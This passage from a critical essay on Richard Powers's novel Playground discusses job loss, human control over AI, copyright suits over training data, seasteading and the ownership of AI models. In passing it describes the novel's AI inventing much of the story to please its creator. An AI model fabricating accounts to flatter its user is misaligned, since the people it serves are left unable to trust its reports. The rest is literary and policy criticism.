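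A thing's human origins don't determine what it becomes. People bred dogs, and dogs have lives of their own. Go programs also support Powers's case better than language models do. A later version of AlphaGo learned by playing against itself, without using human games, and beat its predecessor 100 games to none. It found good moves that people had missed in some 3,000 years of play, although people had invented the game and decided what counted as winning.

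### Lost work and lost control

A humbler self-image is of limited use to someone who has lost a job. When Woodend raised the sense of escalating loss, Powers advised, "Think of it as ongoing change." That may help people bear a loss, but it doesn't replace their income. Chiang expects companies to adopt generative AI to cut costs and perhaps to destroy whole industries before they discover that it doesn't work very well. Lee told Yeon that a growing number of companies say they no longer hire new recruits. Workers can be hurt by these decisions whatever they believe about their place in nature. Carse himself holds that anyone who has to play isn't really playing. Powers never presents his argument as an employment policy, and it could still help people with the loss of status and purpose that comes with losing a job, which for Lee was most of the loss.

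Loss of control is a bigger problem for the argument. Powers wants people to stop treating total control as the aim. That is good advice about the ocean, which people didn't make and don't understand. But people are responsible for the machines they build, and not trying to control a powerful one would be negligent rather than humble. Powers doesn't recommend that, but his argument sets no limit on how much control people should give up.

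Another problem with his consolation is that it would apply even if no humans were left. He said on NPR that whatever happens to individuals or "to our moment in history", "we are part of an infinite game", but that game would go on just as well with squid and software as the only players. He immediately added that "we had better learn how to try to keep on playing", so he evidently wants people to stay in it. To justify that, he needs a further premise, that it matters who is playing. The obvious candidate is a belief that human beings in particular have value, which he could hold without thinking that only humans do.

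### The critics and the ending

In Australian Book Review, Shannon Burns writes that the novel's AI heralds a revolution that "will, we are told, make humans redundant". In *Playground*, Todd is the one who says such things. He tells his AI that people won't survive the ingenuity it has learned from them, and he signs a public statement on the risk of extinction while his own company races ahead. Powers can fairly reply that these are a dying billionaire's opinions. Speaking for himself, Powers makes the much weaker claim that humans are small.

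Howard Trachtman, reviewing the novel for a medical humanities website, finds that AI has surprisingly little influence on the outcome, as if Powers were unsure what it will do to people. He seems wrong about the influence, since the machine turns out to have invented half the story, but he is right about the uncertainty, which Powers admits. Mark Athitakis, in *On Playground, a novel by Richard Powers*, complains that the book is full of simple oppositions, such as life and death or land and water, and that Powers does little to complicate them. Finite and infinite games look like another such opposition. Powers could point out that Carse allows finite games to be played within infinite ones, but the interviews give the impression that finite games are bad and infinite games are good.

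The twist bothered Maitzen most. She writes that it "sucked the life out of the ocean parts", and that she couldn't tell whether the machine or the author was to blame for the book's flatness. Cooperman (2024), in *Richard Powers Makes Your Brain His Playground*, takes a defence from Randy Boyagoda's review in The Atlantic, that the clichés and the unconvincing Black dialogue are deliberate because Powers is showing what an AI would write if it learned from people's biases. This is ingenious, but the same argument could be used to excuse almost any bad page, and Maitzen thought Todd's own chapters were worse. It also weakens Powers's larger argument, because if the machine's chapters are hollow on purpose, they are an odd way to persuade readers that humans aren't the only ones who can make meaning.

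Harrison found the ending "usefully challenging", which shows that a reader can take it the other way. Maitzen's own review gives Powers a better reply to her. She says that the book has the most energy in its descriptions of life underwater, which within the story are the machine's work. They felt lifeless to her once she learned who had made them, much as Chiang would predict, and Powers could ask her to find them more interesting for the same reason. *Playground* is hard to use as a test of this disagreement because Powers wrote those pages himself.

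## Corporate power and extraction

Powers directs most of his criticism at the people who own the new machines rather than at the machines themselves. He objects to extraction, in which a company takes value from a place or a public and gives it little say or return. He also criticizes some rich technologists for wanting to answer to nobody and for believing that life is a contest they can win with enough money and computing power. He is blunt about these last two attitudes, but he says much less about AI itself as a kind of extraction and leaves readers of *Playground* to work most of that out.

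### From phosphate to posts

The Pacific phosphate islands had fascinated Powers for decades. He told NPR, in an interview carried by Hawaiʻi Public Radio, that a few tiny atolls turned out to hold vast deposits of rock for fertiliser just as the world's population was taking off. Mining companies shipped the islands abroad piece by piece to feed everyone else. He calls it a story of "exploitation, abandonment and rejuvenation". In the novel, according to a review in The New York Review of Books, Europeans made a deal with the people of Makatea in the early 1900s, and the mines closed in 1966, leaving pits a hundred feet deep. Harrison adds that some of the residents are children of indentured Chinese and Japanese labourers whom the French brought over.

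Powers himself links the mines to Silicon Valley. He told NPR that he had become increasingly aware of how much Silicon Valley's products mattered for "new forms of capitalism and new forms of colonialism". This seemed unrelated to the islands until he learned that some technology investors wanted to build floating cities at sea. He told Ciabattari that a "Great Game of colonialism and neo-colonialism" toys with Makatea's fate. The phrase "a new form of colonial extraction", though, comes from Shannon Burns, the Australian Book Review critic.

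Powers is much milder about the Playground platform, which he described to Ciabattari as "a structured sandbox of ideas and observations". The extract from the novel in Flaunt is harsher about the business. Users post and compete, and the first substantial revenue comes from "smart tracking ads", which target people based on their behaviour. Todd then looks for ways to keep people logged in and telling the stories of their lives, for a machine to read. He reinvests the profits in the platform until its algorithms have grown into the AI he is talking to. He uses the same posts first to sell advertising and then as material for the machine.

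In return, his users enjoy themselves, and the inventive ones make small fortunes in Playbucks, the platform's currency. The New York Review critic thinks Powers worries less about lost jobs than about how readily people hand over data and control "with each click or like". There was a real parallel in February 2024, when Reddit agreed to let Google train AI on its users' posts for a reported $60 million a year, none of which went to the people who wrote them.

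The comparison with mining has an obvious weakness, because phosphate is gone once a company has dug it up, while a post or a novel is still there after a developer has copied it. The writer loses a say in how others use the work, and possibly some income. That can still be a serious loss, but it is closer to having someone build on your idea without asking than to what happened to Makatea.

Novelists also take material without asking. Powers told Ciabattari that he had never been to French Polynesia but had read everything he could find about it, with a lot of help from the web. He doesn't mention consulting anyone on Makatea. Few people would call his novel extraction, because the island lost nothing by it. AI developers can make the same argument about the books they train on.

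### A million novels

"You've read a million novels, many of them plagiarized," Todd tells his AI in a passage that Maitzen quotes. Taken literally, he is accusing the novelists of copying each other, though it sounds like an admission that their books were pirated. The accusation would suit him, since he answers Rafi's claim to a share of the platform with a similar argument, "All inventions come from everywhere". This is a fairly good theory of where ideas come from, but it doesn't settle who should be paid for them, and Todd ends up paying Rafi anyway.

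A million novels now looks like a low estimate. According to Nicorvo's *A Clanker of a Creator* (2026), Anthropic amassed a library of more than seven million books to build its model Claude. In June 2025, federal judge William Alsup ruled that training on legally acquired books was fair use, which requires no permission, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. By then, according to The Spokesman-Review, lawsuits had revealed that some AI companies downloaded millions of books from "torrent" sites. In July, Alsup let the authors sue Anthropic as a group.

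Anthropic then agreed to pay more than $1.5 billion, the largest copyright settlement in American history. Nicorvo and his wife both have novels on the list of pirated books. In an essay on his site, Nicorvo writes that they each stand to receive $3,000 and owe half to their publishers. The Michigan writer Anne-Marie Oomen told CNHI, a newspaper group, that she expects any payment to be minimal and to come in 2027.

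The settlement compensates authors for piracy, not training. On Alsup's reasoning, a company that buys one copy of a novel and trains on it owes the novelist only the usual royalty on that sale. His ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the settlement ended the case before an appeal could test it. Two days after Alsup ruled, another judge in the same district, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case. But he wrote that training without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing books.

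The Authors Guild (2025) makes much the same argument in comments to the White House's science office. It says that authors can't stop companies from using their work, that the resulting models can produce text that competes unfairly with that work, and that such uses normally require a licence. The point about competition is stronger now than during Powers's book tour, because researchers have since found that readers preferred a model's imitations of an author to those by trained writers.

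But a licence might not save many careers. In The Taper's *Publishers Weekly* (2023), a copyright specialist at the University of Virginia's library argues that copyright can't save the parts of the creative economy that AI could wipe out quickly. Copyright protects particular words, not a style or a genre, so a fully licensed model could put just as many writers out of work. The specialist also points to the 2023 Hollywood strikes, in which writers and actors bargained directly over the use of AI. Some authors have since tried a similar approach with publishers. In an open letter quoted in OPB's *Authors petition publishers to curtail their use of AI* (2025), they accept that AI is "here to stay" and ask publishers, among other things, to hire only human audiobook narrators.

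Powers doesn't discuss these disputes in his interviews with NPR, Flaunt, the Guardian or Ciabattari. Harrison writes that the novel gives the ethics of generative tools only "a side-eye", and that seems right. Todd is grateful to everyone whose words went into his machine, but he doesn't think to ask what they would have wanted.

### Answering to nobody

Powers told NPR that seasteading extends "the libertarian dream" that people can use their ingenuity to escape regulation by making their own rules on the open ocean. Seasteading is a real idea, though the NPR host had assumed that Powers made it up. Garden & Gun's *The Vivid, Visionary World of Richard Powers’s Playground* recalls an afternoon with the investor Peter Thiel, who was backing a plan for a movable, diesel-powered, twelve-thousand-ton structure with room for 270 residents.

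The real seasteading movement also tried to build in French Polynesia. In January 2017, the territory's government signed a memorandum about a floating settlement in its waters with the Seasteading Institute, an American non-profit that Thiel had helped to fund. The plan met local opposition, and the government let the agreement lapse at the end of the year. The seasteaders wanted to get away from governments, but they needed this one's permission. Powers's investors also depend on local consent, since they need an island to build from and its residents can vote no. Powers still gives the investors a fair hearing. The New York Review critic says that the islanders' case for accepting the money is "no straw man".

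In the Guardian interview that AOL reposts, Powers discussed Donald Trump's August 2024 conversation with Elon Musk, in which Trump said not to worry about rising seas, which would create more waterfront property. Powers said this showed him that he had misunderstood American politics. He described it as a battle over patriarchy and white supremacy but also, "maybe primarily", over whether people can call themselves autonomous. He summed up the Trump movement's position as "we are not answerable to anything else".

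This is a persuasive reading of Trump's remark. It fits Musk less well, because Musk argued in the same conversation for a gradual move away from fossil fuels, and Powers's comment is about a political movement, not the owners of AI companies. Powers also conflates two kinds of accountability. Seasteaders want to be free of governments, while Trump was dismissing a limit set by nature. These are separate, since a company can ruin a reef while obeying every law, and voters can approve of it.

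Since then, technology's richest men have had less reason to build at sea, because a company that wants fewer rules can get more from a presidential order than from a platform in the Pacific. Musk joined Trump's government in 2025 to run its cost-cutting effort. He has left that post, but the introduction to Slobodian, Tarnoff and Guida's *It's Musk's World Now* describes him as still "very much enmeshed in the U.S. government and global politics". When Congress refused to stop the states from regulating AI for ten years, Trump tried to do the same by executive order in December 2025, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*.

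Writers disagree about how to understand this corporate power. *Trump Is Only a Symptom* (Dasgupta, 2025) calls the technology leaders "a rival form of political organization" that competes with the American state. Ben Tarnoff told the Carnegie Endowment that he and the historian Quinn Slobodian treat Musk less as an individual with a psychology than as a sign of a wider political and economic system, much as earlier writers treated Henry Ford. Powers, by contrast, portrays Todd Keane as an individual, explaining his empire through a cold father, a lost friend and a need to win. This makes Keane a good character but could mislead a reader about the industry, because another founder with a happier childhood would face the same investors and competitors.

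### Shiny things and the defeat of death

Powers's angriest remark about the industry is in the Flaunt interview. "We are colonized by this diseased culture of commodity, capitalist meaning," he said, adding that people think they can win "if we get enough shiny". He then turned immediately to the people around Stanford who are waiting for the singularity. He had used the language of colonialism to describe Makatea, and here he extends it to everyone, including himself. On this view, the people who run technology companies are extreme examples of a culture that most of their customers share.

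In the novel, Todd's hope of bringing back the dead gives him a reason to collect his users' posts without limit. Resurrection is also a convenient promise for any company, because nobody can show that it has failed while the singularity is still expected.

But wanting to defeat death isn't especially capitalist. Todd got the idea from a book that Rafi showed him, and the extract mentions Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian librarian who taught that humanity's common task was to raise all the dead through science. Fyodorov lived like a monk and disapproved of property, including property in ideas. Wanting to live longer isn't diseased either, and people go to the doctor for that reason. Powers is more convincing about the harm of waiting, because someone who expects a machine to fix everything soon has less reason to look after a reef or a friend now.

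### Who owns the models

Powers's complaints are mostly about ownership and motives. If a public university had built Todd's machine from posts used with their authors' consent, much of his case against the Playground platform would no longer apply, but he could still ask what such machines do to people's sense of themselves. The talk of immortality could also continue whoever owned the machine, as Fyodorov's example suggests.

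Ownership matters more now because of the amount of money involved. Nicorvo rightly calls the $1.5 billion settlement "peanuts" beside the cost of the hardware that runs Claude. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a plan to spend $50 billion on data centres in the United States, about 33 times the settlement. Very few organisations can commit that much, and those that can would treat a fine large enough to destroy a publisher as a modest business expense.

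Open models address part of this problem by weakening a company's hold over its users. Some developers, such as DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, let anyone download a model's weights, the connection strengths set during training, and run the model on their own machines. The New York Review critic notes that *Playground* describes a time in the 1970s and 1980s when programmers freely shared code and ideas, before the rush for profit. Open models don't help a novelist whose book was used in training, and they make accountability harder in one respect, because nobody can recall a harmful model once thousands of people have copies.

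Public models can be trained with more respect for consent. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus with its weights and an account of its training data. The developers excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI training. Apertus was well behind the best commercial models, so for now anyone who insists on such a model has to accept a weaker one.

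The best argument on the other side is that who owns AI matters less than who can use it. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, makes this argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators in the United States kept only about 2 per cent of the value their innovations created in the second half of the twentieth century, while the rest went to everyone else, mainly through lower prices. If AI follows that pattern, a few people will become extremely rich, but people who could never have afforded a tutor, a translator or a programmer will gain far more in total. Breaking up the companies or making them license every book might slow this down, which would hurt the poorest users most.

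Powers's own history of phosphate supports this argument. Fertiliser from Makatea fed millions of people, who gained far more from it than the mining companies did, but the islanders had to live among the pits. A large total benefit doesn't show that the people who supplied the material got a fair deal, and Nordhaus's average leaves out who bore the losses. The average also comes from an economy in which competitors could usually copy an invention and bring its price down, which is harder when a competitor needs tens of billions of dollars to start.

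Powers proposes no policy for any of this in the four conversations, whether licences, taxes, regulation or public ownership. He told Flaunt that people must give up "the finite game of human exceptionalism" and "keep on playing", which is advice about how to live and wouldn't change any company. The novel is more practical. Everyone on Makatea who can write their name, including children, gets a vote on the investors' plan, and the islanders can question the investors' AI before they decide. No AI developer has offered anything like that to the people whose work it trained on. Even so, the islanders can afford to turn the investors down only because Todd, a technology billionaire, gives them his fortune, and Todd's own AI made up this story to please him.
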